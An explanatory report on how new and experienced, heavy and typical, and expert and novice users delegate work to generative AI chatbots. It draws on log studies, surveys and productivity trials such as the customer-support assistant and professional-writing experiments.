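# Expert and novice use of generative AI: what each delegates, and what it means for work

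## What makes someone an expert user, and how use is measured

Generative AI chatbots answer ordinary-language requests with text, code or images. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best known of them, in November 2022, and Anthropic released the first Claude model in March 2023. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of monthly users of all conversational AI systems above one billion.

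These users make very different requests and get very different results, and researchers have offered four explanations. AI may help beginners most, since it supplies what they lack. It may instead be most useful to people who know the subject, because they can specify the work and catch mistakes. Using AI may be a separate skill that people learn by practice. Or the differences may come from the jobs people hold, what their employers provide and what they need done. Some of the disagreement is over definitions, because studies use "expert" and "experienced" to mean at least four things.

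### Four kinds of expertise

Tenure is the time since a person signed up for an AI tool. Anthropic calls people with more than six months of tenure experienced users and everyone else new users. Amount of use separates heavy users, who are near the top of the range, from typical users, who are near the middle, though the cut-offs vary between studies. Knowledge of the subject separates domain experts from domain novices, regardless of their practice with AI. Seniority is experience in a job, and it separates senior from junior workers.

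One person can score high on one of these measures and low on the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of its coding tool Claude Code, gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python and wants a script that reconciles accounts, i.e. checks that two sets of records agree. The accountant knows precisely which rules the script must enforce and notices the unusual end-of-month case that the script gets wrong. Anthropic counts this person as an expert at the task, but the accountant might have signed up last week, open the tool twice a month, and be in the second year of the job. The report's opposite example is a senior engineer asking a first question about the language Rust, who is a beginner at Rust despite the job title.

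Real data also show that long-time users can be light users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from established users. About 64% of them reported more than a year of use, but the median user had roughly one conversation every four days. In a survey of 93 people, Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, found that how much people used ChatGPT and how many kinds of task they gave it formed two separate dimensions, although the raw answers were also positively correlated.

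How long people have used generative AI and how much they use it are separate measures, but they can be related. Among the 52 people whose histories Cheng and colleagues examined, the number of messages per person roughly doubled each year. A study that compares long-standing users with recent ones is therefore likely to compare heavier users with lighter ones too, unless it adjusts for amount of use.

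### How a conversation becomes a data point

Most large studies of AI use start from logs, the stored records of conversations. The AI company draws a sample, a language model reads each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it, and software adds up the answers. Researchers see shares and averages, not individual chats. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this and later renamed it Anthropic Insights. OpenAI also used automated tools for its ChatGPT study, and its researchers read no messages.

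The January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, gives the fullest account of the labels. Anthropic (2026) sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chat service, and one million records from its API, which other software uses to call the model, all from a single week in November 2025.

Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. The most common match on Claude.ai was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of conversations. The label describes the request, not the person who made it. For example, the category for teaching and library work accounted for 15% of conversations, largely because it includes help with coursework, so it covers students as well as teachers. The label also doesn't show the size of the job, since debugging can mean fixing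 one function or reworking a whole codebase, so Claude also estimates how long a competent professional would need without AI. The average estimate was about 3.3 hours for software requests and 1.8 hours for requests about everyday life.

Another label records the purpose of each conversation. In the November sample, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal matters. Chatterji and colleagues sort ChatGPT messages only into work and non-work, and the non-work share grew from 53% to more than 70% over the period they studied. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because they come from different products, one counts conversations and the other messages, and the categories do not match.

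A third label describes how the person and the model divide the work. Anthropic uses five types of interaction and groups them under two headings:

- Automation covers "directive" conversations, in which the user gives a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and "feedback loops", in which the user hands over the task but reports back on how it went.
- Augmentation covers "task iteration", in which the two refine a piece of work together, "validation", in which the user asks for comments on existing work, and "learning", in which the user asks for an explanation.

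A task can be fully automated and still leave the AI little to decide, as when a user asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French. The shares also change for reasons that have little to do with users' skill. Directive conversations fell from 39% in August 2025 to 32% in November. Between those dates, Anthropic added features such as file creation and memory, and switched to a newer model for labelling the conversations. Anthropic describes the effect of such switches as modest, but a change of a few points between two editions is weak evidence that people have changed their habits.

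The last label is success, which is measured in two ways. Judged success means that a model concludes from the transcript that the user got what they set out to get. By that measure, 67% of Claude.ai conversations succeeded in November 2025. Verified success, which Anthropic uses for Claude Code, also requires hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, code that the user commits to a project, or the user's explicit confirmation. Managers scored slightly higher than software engineers on verified success, but Anthropic acknowledges that this may be because managers are more likely to mention that they got what they asked for. In the same study, a model also rates the user's knowledge of the subject from the transcript.

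Anthropic compared these labels with a human researcher's judgements on a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback. It calls the results "directionally accurate", meaning they are good enough to tell that one group of tasks is harder than another, but not to measure exactly how hard either is. For success, a simple question agreed with the human ratings better than an elaborate one. Claude Code allows a firmer test because it automatically records whether any code changed. Code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as writing or modifying code.

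OpenAI's check was more limited. It used 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and the human raters often disagreed with one another, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a newsletter critique of the study by Chatterji and colleagues. WildChat is also not well suited to measuring use at work. Outside researchers tested questions on it before applying them to Claude's logs, and Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on real traffic, because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use.

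### What the transcript leaves out

Labels assigned to a chat cannot show what happened after it ended. Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone used the code from a session, or whether it had any economic value. Cheng and colleagues have the same problem with personal advice, because chat logs often don't show whether the user followed it. A chat may count as a success even if a manager later rejects the report it produced, and a user who abandoned a chat may already have found the idea they needed. This is a serious gap when comparing experts with novices, because they may differ mainly in what they refuse to use.

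Logs from one company also don't record practice gained elsewhere. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 312 of 408 eligible ChatGPT donors (76.5%) used another chatbot or AI service more than once a month. Someone with three years on ChatGPT who opens a Claude account today counts as a new user in Anthropic's data. Such errors put experienced users in the "new" group, which probably makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

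### Surveys against logs

Surveys can collect information that logs omit, such as a person's job, seniority, employer and opinion of the results. Anthropic began a survey in April 2026 because it could not see Claude's effects outside sessions, according to the June edition of its index (Anthropic, 2026). However, survey answers depend on respondents' memories, which can be wrong.

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken compared survey answers from 24 respondents with ChatGPT histories donated by 24 people, using the same questions for both. The amount of use was similar. Sessions were about equally long, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more of them per week. The two groups differed more in prompt length and range of tasks. Paragraph-length prompts (21 to 60 words) were 54 percentage points more common as the typical prompt in the survey group, while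 one-line prompts were 42 points more common in the logs. The median survey respondent named two families of task, while the median log contained four, and coding and translation accounted for most of that difference.

Voncken's explanation is that people asked what they "usually" do recall a few long, deliberate requests and forget the quick ones. This is plausible, but the thesis cannot prove it. To protect privacy, it did not link anyone's answers to their own log, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of user. The program that sorted prompts into task families also made many errors. It scored 0.63, where 1 means it missed no label and added no false one, and false labels can make a log look more varied than it was. The thesis reduced that risk by counting a family only if it supplied at least five prompts and a tenth of the person's total.

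Cheng and colleagues compared self-reports and logs from the same people. Their 52 participants described their own use before a tool analysed their logs, and only 12 correctly named the role they most often gave the AI when they asked about personal matters. Asking it to make a decision ranked third in their reports and first in their logs. Differences between samples cannot explain this mismatch, but the study covers only personal questions, so it does not show that people misremember how they use AI at work.

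People can misjudge even how much they use AI. In an experiment with simple tasks, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants expected to use AI on 33% of tasks but used it on 47%. They were predicting their use rather than recalling it, which may be why Voncken's respondents were more accurate. Surveys seem to give a fair idea of who uses AI often but a poor idea of what they do with it. For example, a survey finding that domain experts write longer prompts may show only that they remember their longer prompts.

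### Percentages and selection effects

Differences between groups of users are often small, so it matters whether they are reported in percent or percentage points. A success rate that rises from 50% to 55% has gone up by 5 percentage points, or 10%. In the March 2026 edition of its index, subtitled *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reports a "10% higher success rate" for experienced users in the summary and a lead of about 5 percentage points in the simplest version of the analysis. Both can be right if new users succeed about half the time, but reading the 10% as 10 percentage points would double the effect.

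A harder problem is the selection effect, a difference that arises because the groups contain different people or tasks, not because of the factor under study. Suppose that programmers signed up early and that chatbots are good at programming. Experienced users would then succeed more often even if nobody had learned anything. People who got poor results may also have left, and Anthropic cannot observe anyone who signed up a year ago and has since stopped. Researchers can control for differences in tasks by comparing experienced and new users within the same narrow task, such as corporate financial analysis, but this does not control for differences in the users' talent, motivation or subject knowledge.

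Recruitment can skew a study toward experienced users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which is sensible for a study of how habits evolve but excludes beginners. Samples of conversations also overrepresent frequent users, since a person who held forty chats in the sampled week has forty times as many chances to appear as someone who held one.

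### Who holds the data

Much of the evidence on how people use chatbots comes from the companies that sell them, because they own the logs. These companies have a commercial interest in the findings. For instance, a finding that people get better results with practice also gives customers a reason to keep subscribing. WIRED, as excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, cited four unnamed people who said that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic research team's scope. Tom Cunningham, a co-author of *How People Use ChatGPT*, was among the staff who left. According to Gizmodo, he wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect working as the company's advocacy arm.

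This is more a reason to ask which questions the companies don't study than to distrust each number they publish. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses often address the company's questions rather than those of outside researchers. OpenAI has invited outside proposals on AI's economic effects, but judges them partly on how well they fit the programme's priorities. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three research groups study their own questions, each using roughly 250,000 conversations. The contracts limited Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and left the groups free to publish unwelcome results. However, Claude labelled the conversations, and no outside researcher could read them to check the labels.

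## Which tasks new and experienced users give to chatbots

Experienced users bring more work to chatbots than new users do, and new users bring more personal requests, but the two groups' habits overlap heavily. The most detailed figures come from the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, which covers conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a third-party summary of that edition, lists these shares by tenure:

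| Purpose of conversation | New users | Experienced users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 41.6% | 48.9% | +7.3 points |
| Personal | 44.3% | 40.3% | −4.0 points |
| Coursework | 14.1% | 10.8% | −3.3 points |

Experienced users devote a somewhat larger share of their conversations to work than new users do. But about two in five of their conversations are still about personal matters, and new users devote about the same proportion to work. If the two groups held equal numbers of conversations, experienced users would account for 54% of the work conversations and 48% of the personal ones, so knowing a conversation's purpose would barely help anyone guess how long ago the user signed up.

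Personal use of Claude varies more with the day of the week than with how long people have used it. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. That increase is more than three times the 4-point gap between new and experienced users, though some of it may come from different people using Claude at weekends.

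These figures are also shares, not amounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of ChatGPT accounts from sign-up and found that people sent 50% more messages a day after six months. If Claude users' conversations increased at the same rate, someone who began with 10 a week, 4.4 of them personal, would have 15 a week after six months, about 6 of them personal. An experienced user can therefore ask for more recipes than a beginner even if recipes make up a smaller share of their use.

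Six months is an arbitrary line, but Anthropic got similar results with other definitions of high tenure. It also plotted personal use against days since sign-up. People who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. Anthropic compared people who joined at different times rather than following the same people through their first year, so a typical person's personal use may not drop by six points.

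The contrast looks much sharper at the extremes. Anthropic grouped similar requests into clusters and calculated the average tenure of each cluster's users. The clusters with the longest average tenure included AI research, git operations (managing the saved versions of a codebase), revising manuscripts and raising money for a startup. Those with the shortest included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party.

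Such a ranking orders tasks by how lopsided their use is, regardless of how common they are, so AI research could top the list while making up a tiny part of what experienced users do. The week was also unusual because it included the Super Bowl, which may be one reason newcomers asked about sports scores and party food. Anthropic notes that its Super Bowl advertisements brought in many first-time users during the sampling period.

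### Which outputs are for work

For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic added a label for a conversation's main output, which the labels "work" and "personal" don't show. The new label has more than 30 categories. Anthropic applied it to ordinary chats and to Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, and found an output in 93% of conversations. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

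Some outputs are mostly for work and others mostly for personal use. Work accounted for 82% of conversations that produced database queries, 81% of those that produced blog posts or articles and 80% of those that produced marketing content. More than 80% of conversations that produced creative writing, guidance or recipes were personal.

Formal writing is therefore more common among one group of users and creative writing among the other. Personal creative writing was mostly fan fiction, poetry and invented worlds. Only 13% of creative writing was for work, mainly scripts for short videos, screenplays and speeches. A study with a single category for writing would count a poem and a trade article as the same task, and could miss the difference between the two groups.

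Other outputs divide almost evenly between work and personal use. Plans and strategies were 44% work and 49% personal, because the category includes business strategies as well as travel itineraries and workout schedules. Translation was 42% work and 44% personal.

The output people got from chatbots varied with the purpose of the conversation. A fifth of work conversations produced a document or report, followed by explanations (9%), draft emails (7%), and summaries or analyses (6%). In coursework, the most common outputs were documents (21%) and explanations (20%). Personal conversations most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%), and only 6% produced a document.

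Personal use also covers more than entertainment. At weekends, Claude's traffic shifts from business correspondence and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A new user with a high share of personal conversations may be asking about a diagnosis, which can matter more to them than marketing copy.

Anthropic did not break down these outputs by how long people had been users, so they can only suggest what each group makes. Experienced users lean towards manuscripts and fundraising, which fits with the documents and articles among the outputs. Newcomers' haikus fit with the creative writing.

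Experienced users' prompts take an average of 12.3 years of schooling to understand and new users' prompts take 11.5, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. This difference may reflect the tasks each group chooses rather than how its members write. Requests for recipes or guidance need fewer than 10 years of schooling on average, while requests that lead to academic papers need more than 16, so a group that asks for fewer recipes will score higher even if its members write no differently.

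### Heavy and typical users at work

Amount of use separates people far more than tenure does. For OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), published in December, the company compared workers at the 95th percentile of use with the median worker, among people whose employers pay for ChatGPT. The heavy users sent 6 times as many messages overall, with larger gaps for individual tasks:

| Task | Messages at the 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
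|---|---|
| Coding | 17 |
| Writing and communication | 11 |
| Analysis and calculations | 10 |
| How-to and procedural guidance | 9 |
| Information gathering | 9 |
| Creative media | 8 |

All six multiples are higher than the overall figure of 6, probably because OpenAI ranked workers separately for each task. The median worker for coding sends very few coding messages but may send many about something else.

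For this reason, the multiples don't show how heavy users divide their time. Suppose the median worker sends 2 coding messages and 20 writing messages a month. At OpenAI's multiples, workers at the 95th percentile would send 34 about coding and 220 about writing. Coding would have the larger multiple, but these workers would still send far more messages about writing.

Jobs explain part of the coding gap, since programmers have far more reason than recruiters to ask about code, but they probably don't explain all of it. OpenAI also compared people who work in data analysis, and the heavy users sent 16 times as many messages to ChatGPT's data-analysis tool as the median user. People with the same type of job can have different duties, but such a large gap among them suggests that their habits differ too.

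Lighter users are less likely to have tried the more specialised features. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% the reasoning models and 12% search. Among daily users, the figures were 3%, 1% and 1%. People who open the tool every day have more chances to try each feature, so trying more features may be a result of heavy use as much as a cause of it.

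Coding is also spreading beyond technical jobs. Outside engineering, IT and research, coding messages grew by an average of 36% over six months. OpenAI did not report how long these workers had been using ChatGPT, so the heavy users in its figures may not be experienced.

### What people ask ChatGPT outside company accounts

Consumer users of ChatGPT bring it a different mix of tasks than Claude users bring to Claude. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, according to National Review's summary of the study. On Claude.ai, tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations in February 2026. The categories and units differ, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap. An experienced Claude user is therefore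 probably more likely to be a programmer than an experienced ChatGPT user, so findings about experienced users of one product may not apply to the other.

Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT at work, accounting for 40% of work messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change text they supplied, rather than write something new.

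Chatterji and colleagues also compared people by when they joined. Later cohorts sent a larger share of non-work messages than earlier ones, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), but the differences were fairly small and non-work messages were the majority in every cohort. Claude users differed in the same direction and by a similarly modest amount.

In an update to these data, OpenAI reports that the balance between work and non-work use on consumer accounts continued to follow past trends in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) adds that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something when they use it at work as when they use it elsewhere. Outside work, the largest category is asking for information or clarification. This finding compares two settings, so despite the title it is not evidence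 that people move from asking to doing as they gain experience.

The same update reports that multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of messages worldwide, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026. A new feature can quickly change what both new and existing users ask for, so a comparison of users in 2024 with users in 2026 partly reflects changes in the product.

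### What surveys add

Surveys can also reach people who use several chatbots or none. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 64% used them "very often" for practical tasks, such as generating text, coding or looking up facts, and another 27% did so occasionally. For planning and brainstorming, 36% used them very often and 39% occasionally. Fewer used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support (31%), deep conversations (25%) or role-play (14%).

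These categories don't separate work from personal use. Checking a sports score means looking up a fact, so it counts as a practical task, as coding does. Making a meal plan counts as planning.

Enock and Margetts also asked how long people had been using chatbots. Of the weekly users, 55.5% had started over a year earlier and another 27.3% had started between 6 and 12 months earlier. By Anthropic's six-month standard, about 83% of weekly users were already experienced at the end of 2025, although many of the striking examples come from new users.

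The survey therefore has the data needed to compare the tasks of new and experienced users, but Enock and Margetts analysed the tasks by age, gender, education and politics instead. They have published the anonymised answers, so someone else could make the comparison.

Their results suggest that a comparison of new and experienced users would have to account for age and education. Younger people were more likely to use chatbots for all five kinds of activity. People with a degree were more likely to use them for practical tasks and planning, but education made no significant difference to use for emotional support, deep conversation or role-play. If early adopters were also younger or better educated, a difference between new and experienced users might be due to age or education.

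Having a degree raised the odds of using chatbots for practical tasks by 86%, but this amounts to a small difference in the share of people who did so. Odds compare the people who do something with the people who don't, so a share of 90% corresponds to odds of nine to one. Because about nine in ten regular users already did practical tasks at least occasionally, an 86% increase in the odds would mean a rise from, for example, 88% to 93%.

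The sample also leans towards people who are comfortable online. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies, and 93% of their respondents had tried a chatbot. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC in which 58% of people in the UK had done so. The breakdown of tasks among regular users may be less affected, but we can probably learn little from the survey about people who are just starting.

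In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their actual use, comparing their occupations with their requests. Judging by the results, a senior job title is a poor guide to what someone delegates. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that managers use Claude for things other than managing.

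People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do alone about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement and knowledge of the context. Those with at least 15 years of experience were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. These answers are opinions about AI's abilities, not records of what people delegated. The most senior workers may have given lower estimates because their tasks are harder to hand over.

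### Coding has moved from chat to agents

Chat records increasingly leave out the largest jobs people delegate to AI. Programmers used to paste code into a chat window and copy the answer back. Many now use agents such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which read files, write code and run tests over many steps. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API data, which include Claude Code.

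People who move work from a chatbot to an agent can appear to use AI less for work. Suppose a programmer has 20 chats a week, 12 about code and 8 personal, so 40% are personal. If 10 of the coding jobs move to Claude Code, 8 of the remaining 10 chats are personal. The personal share has doubled to 80%, although the programmer still delegates as much work to AI as before.

Anthropic's shares by user tenure average roughly the same as its overall figures for Claude.ai, so they seem to cover chat but not agents. If experienced users were the first to move their coding out of chat, the real gap in work use between them and new users is larger than 7 points. That is plausible because the earliest adopters were often technical, but the chat figures are not enough to confirm it.

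Counting messages is also misleading, because someone who delegates a whole job would seem to use AI less than someone who works through it line by line. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt.

The effect also appears in comparisons between companies. In a report on its business customers, OpenAI measured use by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that its models generated. The heaviest-using firms generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, but sending more messages explained only 36% of that gap. The rest came from asking for more complex work, supplying more context and getting longer outputs. The heaviest-using firms also sent 16 times as many Codex messages per worker as typical firms, while the gaps for search, file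 uploads and data analysis were smaller.

That difference has probably grown, although the definitions vary. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (August 2026) reports that firms in the top tenth of use generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. Tokens are also an imperfect measure, because a long answer is not always useful. All of these figures are averages across firms, and a firm can have a high average because a few teams run agents all day.

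Anthropic reports that over seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people increasingly used the tool to run software, analyse data and write documents that contain no code. Reports and analyses are among the most common products of work chats, so chat records may soon miss much of that work, as they already miss some coding.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers consumer use up to September 2026, has the same gap. It excludes company accounts and Codex, and OpenAI says that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. The finding that most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work applies to personal accounts, and many professionals now do their work outside those accounts.

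### Later adopters bring everyday tasks

The average can also shift because new people arrive. Early adopters of a technology tend to have a specific, valuable use for it, while later adopters bring a much wider range of everyday tasks. Suppose 100 early users each devote 40% of their conversations to personal matters, and 100 newcomers join who each devote 50%. If everyone holds the same number of conversations, the overall share rises from 40% to 45% even though no one's habits have changed.

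Anthropic sees this pattern on Claude.ai. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and the share taken up by the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. Anthropic estimates a task's value from the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. The average task value fell from $49.30 in Anthropic's first report to $47.90 in February 2026, mostly because users asked more often about simple things such as sports results and weather, and because coding moved to the API.

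The arrival of new users cannot explain the whole rise in personal use, however. Experienced users, who had all signed up by mid-August 2025, had a personal share of 40.3% in February, above the 35% for all users in November.

School holidays account for much of that difference. Coursework's share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on a break and by 5 points where term was in session, and any fall in coursework automatically raises the other two shares. Personal conversations made up 43% of non-coursework conversations in November. In February, they made up 45% for experienced users, close to the November average, and 52% for new ones. Only November figures split by tenure could show whether experienced users changed at all.

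On ChatGPT, by contrast, existing users must have changed how they used it. The non-work share rose from 53% to 73% in only a year. Cohorts differed only slightly from one another, so adding newer ones could not have raised the overall share by 20 points.

The best evidence on how individuals' use changes comes from *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, for which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people, a total of 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. For 449 long-term users, the researchers compared each person's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months later. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. The share requesting information fell by 10.6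 points, and the share asking ChatGPT to carry out a task fell by 3.0 points.

People still asked for help in nearly all of the 400 expressive conversations that one of the researchers read, whether they wanted information, advice or a task done. One person, for example, listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Long-term users may have learned to supply more context, or may have grown more comfortable confiding in the chatbot.

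The participants did small paid jobs online, and many were students, so office workers may have changed differently. Self-expression can also be part of work use, as when someone vents about a manager while asking for help with a work email. But requests to carry out tasks fell slightly, which suggests that months of practice don't generally lead people to delegate more work.

People who started at different times also changed in similar ways at the same time, which suggests that new models or wider social habits mattered more than each person's months of practice. The high share of work tasks among Claude's experienced users is therefore more likely to reflect who signed up early than what those people learned to delegate.

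## The view that AI helps beginners most

In this view, AI helps beginners most because it supplies knowledge they lack. A new customer-service agent may not know which question to ask first, while an experienced one does. A chatbot that suggests the question helps the new agent a great deal and the experienced agent hardly at all, so the gap between them shrinks. Conversable Economist's *Some evidence on AI productivity and labor markets* (2026), a blog post on recent research, describes this "skill compression" as a pattern common to several studies, in which AI raises the output of weaker workers most. This could reduce inequality within an occupation.

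If generative AI helps beginners most, that would be a break with the past. Earlier computers followed explicit rules, so they took over routine work and raised demand for people who could program or analyse data. Generative AI can supply some of the reasoning and writing. The economist David Autor argues that people with limited formal training could therefore do work that used to require extensive education (cited in Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*). Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reviewed research up to March 2026 and found that less experienced or less skilled workers usually gained most, with notable exceptions.

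"Beginner" here means someone who is junior at work, has weak past results or has less education, rather than someone new to AI. Most participants in the main trials had little or no practice with the tool, whatever their skill at the job, so these trials can't show whether experienced users get more out of AI than new ones.

### An AI assistant in customer support

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025). The paper covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells software to small businesses. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of which the agent spent working out what was wrong.

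The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. During a chat, it showed the agent suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw these, and could send, edit or ignore each suggested reply.

The company introduced the assistant in stages. Agents had to attend a three-hour online training session before they could use it. Only two people led these sessions, and managers sent members of the same team at different times to avoid disrupting the service. On the average team, 5% of agents had the assistant in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare the change in an agent's results after getting the assistant with the change among agents who did not yet have it.

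Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, so the comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment. Agents who eventually got the assistant were resolving 2.0 chats an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each agent with their own earlier record and adjusting for time in the job. The company had also run a pilot with about 50 agents and randomly chosen half of them to receive the assistant. The results were similar, but the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared the agents who received the assistant with other agents.

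The main outcome, the number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour, rose by 0.30 from an average of 1.97, or 15%. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. On average, the share of problems resolved and customers' satisfaction barely changed.

The gains were very uneven:

| Group of agents | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Weakest fifth by past performance | +0.5 (36%) |
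| Strongest fifth by past performance | No significant change |
| Less than one month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

The researchers controlled for time in the job when comparing agents by performance, and for performance when comparing them by time in the job, so being new and being weak at the work were each associated with a larger gain. Among the strongest and the most experienced agents, customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved fell slightly. The first version of the study, from 2023, reported an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novice and low-skilled agents, and other authors still quote those figures.

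New agents also became competent sooner with the assistant. Those without it started at about 1.8 resolutions an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from their first day reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months. By industry estimates, 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, so a large part of the workforce is always new. A company whose staff stay for years would probably get a smaller average gain from the same tool.

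Chance can produce part of such a pattern. Agents tend to improve after a bad month and decline after a very good one, with or without AI. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted the raw results, productivity rose among weak, middling and strong agents alike. If chance alone had produced the pattern, the strong agents' productivity should have fallen.

### How the best agents' habits spread

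The proposed explanation is how the AI company trained the assistant. It trained GPT-3 further on past customer chats, labelled by whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents know things that are hard to put in a manual, such as when to ask another question before proposing a fix, or how to calm an angry customer. The model can pick up these habits from examples and suggest them to everyone. Weak agents would therefore gain more, because the suggestions are close to what strong agents already write.

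Consistent with this account, agents who followed the fewest of the AI's suggestions in their first month became about 10% more productive, while those who followed the most gained close to 25%. But agents chose how many suggestions to follow, so those with the most to gain may have followed more of them.

The researchers also measured how similar the agents' messages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity between weak and strong agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the assistant. Before the rollout, the similarity between a single agent's own chats from different months was only 0.67, so the rise closed about half the gap to that level. Weak agents' messages changed more than strong agents' did, which suggests that weak agents began to write more like strong ones. A change in the problems customers brought could also have altered the wording, and the researchers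 call this evidence only suggestive.

Agents appear to have learned from the assistant rather than only copying its suggestions, because they stayed faster when it stopped working. During software outages, which lasted minutes or hours, their chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant. Agents were barely faster in an outage one month after getting the assistant, but clearly faster after three months. This improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who often ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months of access.

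This is the study's best evidence that the agents themselves learned good habits, but the figures are rough. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter with the assistant working, a smaller reduction than during outages. The difference probably arose because outages were too rare for a precise estimate, or because customers brought different problems during them, not because agents were faster without help. The researchers could also measure only the length of these chats, not whether the agent solved the problem.

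The assistant saved the most time, about 14%, on moderately rare problems, compared with 10% on the most common and 11% on the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle the common problems, and the model had few examples of the rarest. Among problems that were equally common overall, the assistant saved more time on those the individual agent had rarely seen.

The mechanism could also weaken over time. The strongest agents gradually followed more of the model's suggestions, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. If their chats come to consist largely of those suggestions, later versions of the model will have fewer new examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this during their study.

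### The early trials with writers and programmers

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar narrowing in professional writing. In January and February 2023 they recruited 453 professionals with college degrees, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each completed two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes from their own field, such as a press release or a delicate email, and earned a bonus for quality. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated editing program, so that both groups had the same extra step. Professionals from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

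The ChatGPT group earned 18% higher grades on the second task and finished it 11 minutes sooner than the control group, which took 27 minutes on average. In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). In the ChatGPT group, the correlation was 0.14.

People with low first grades gained one to two points, while people with high first grades kept their grades. Both groups saved about ten minutes, so an employer who cares mainly about speed would have seen little difference in how much they benefited.

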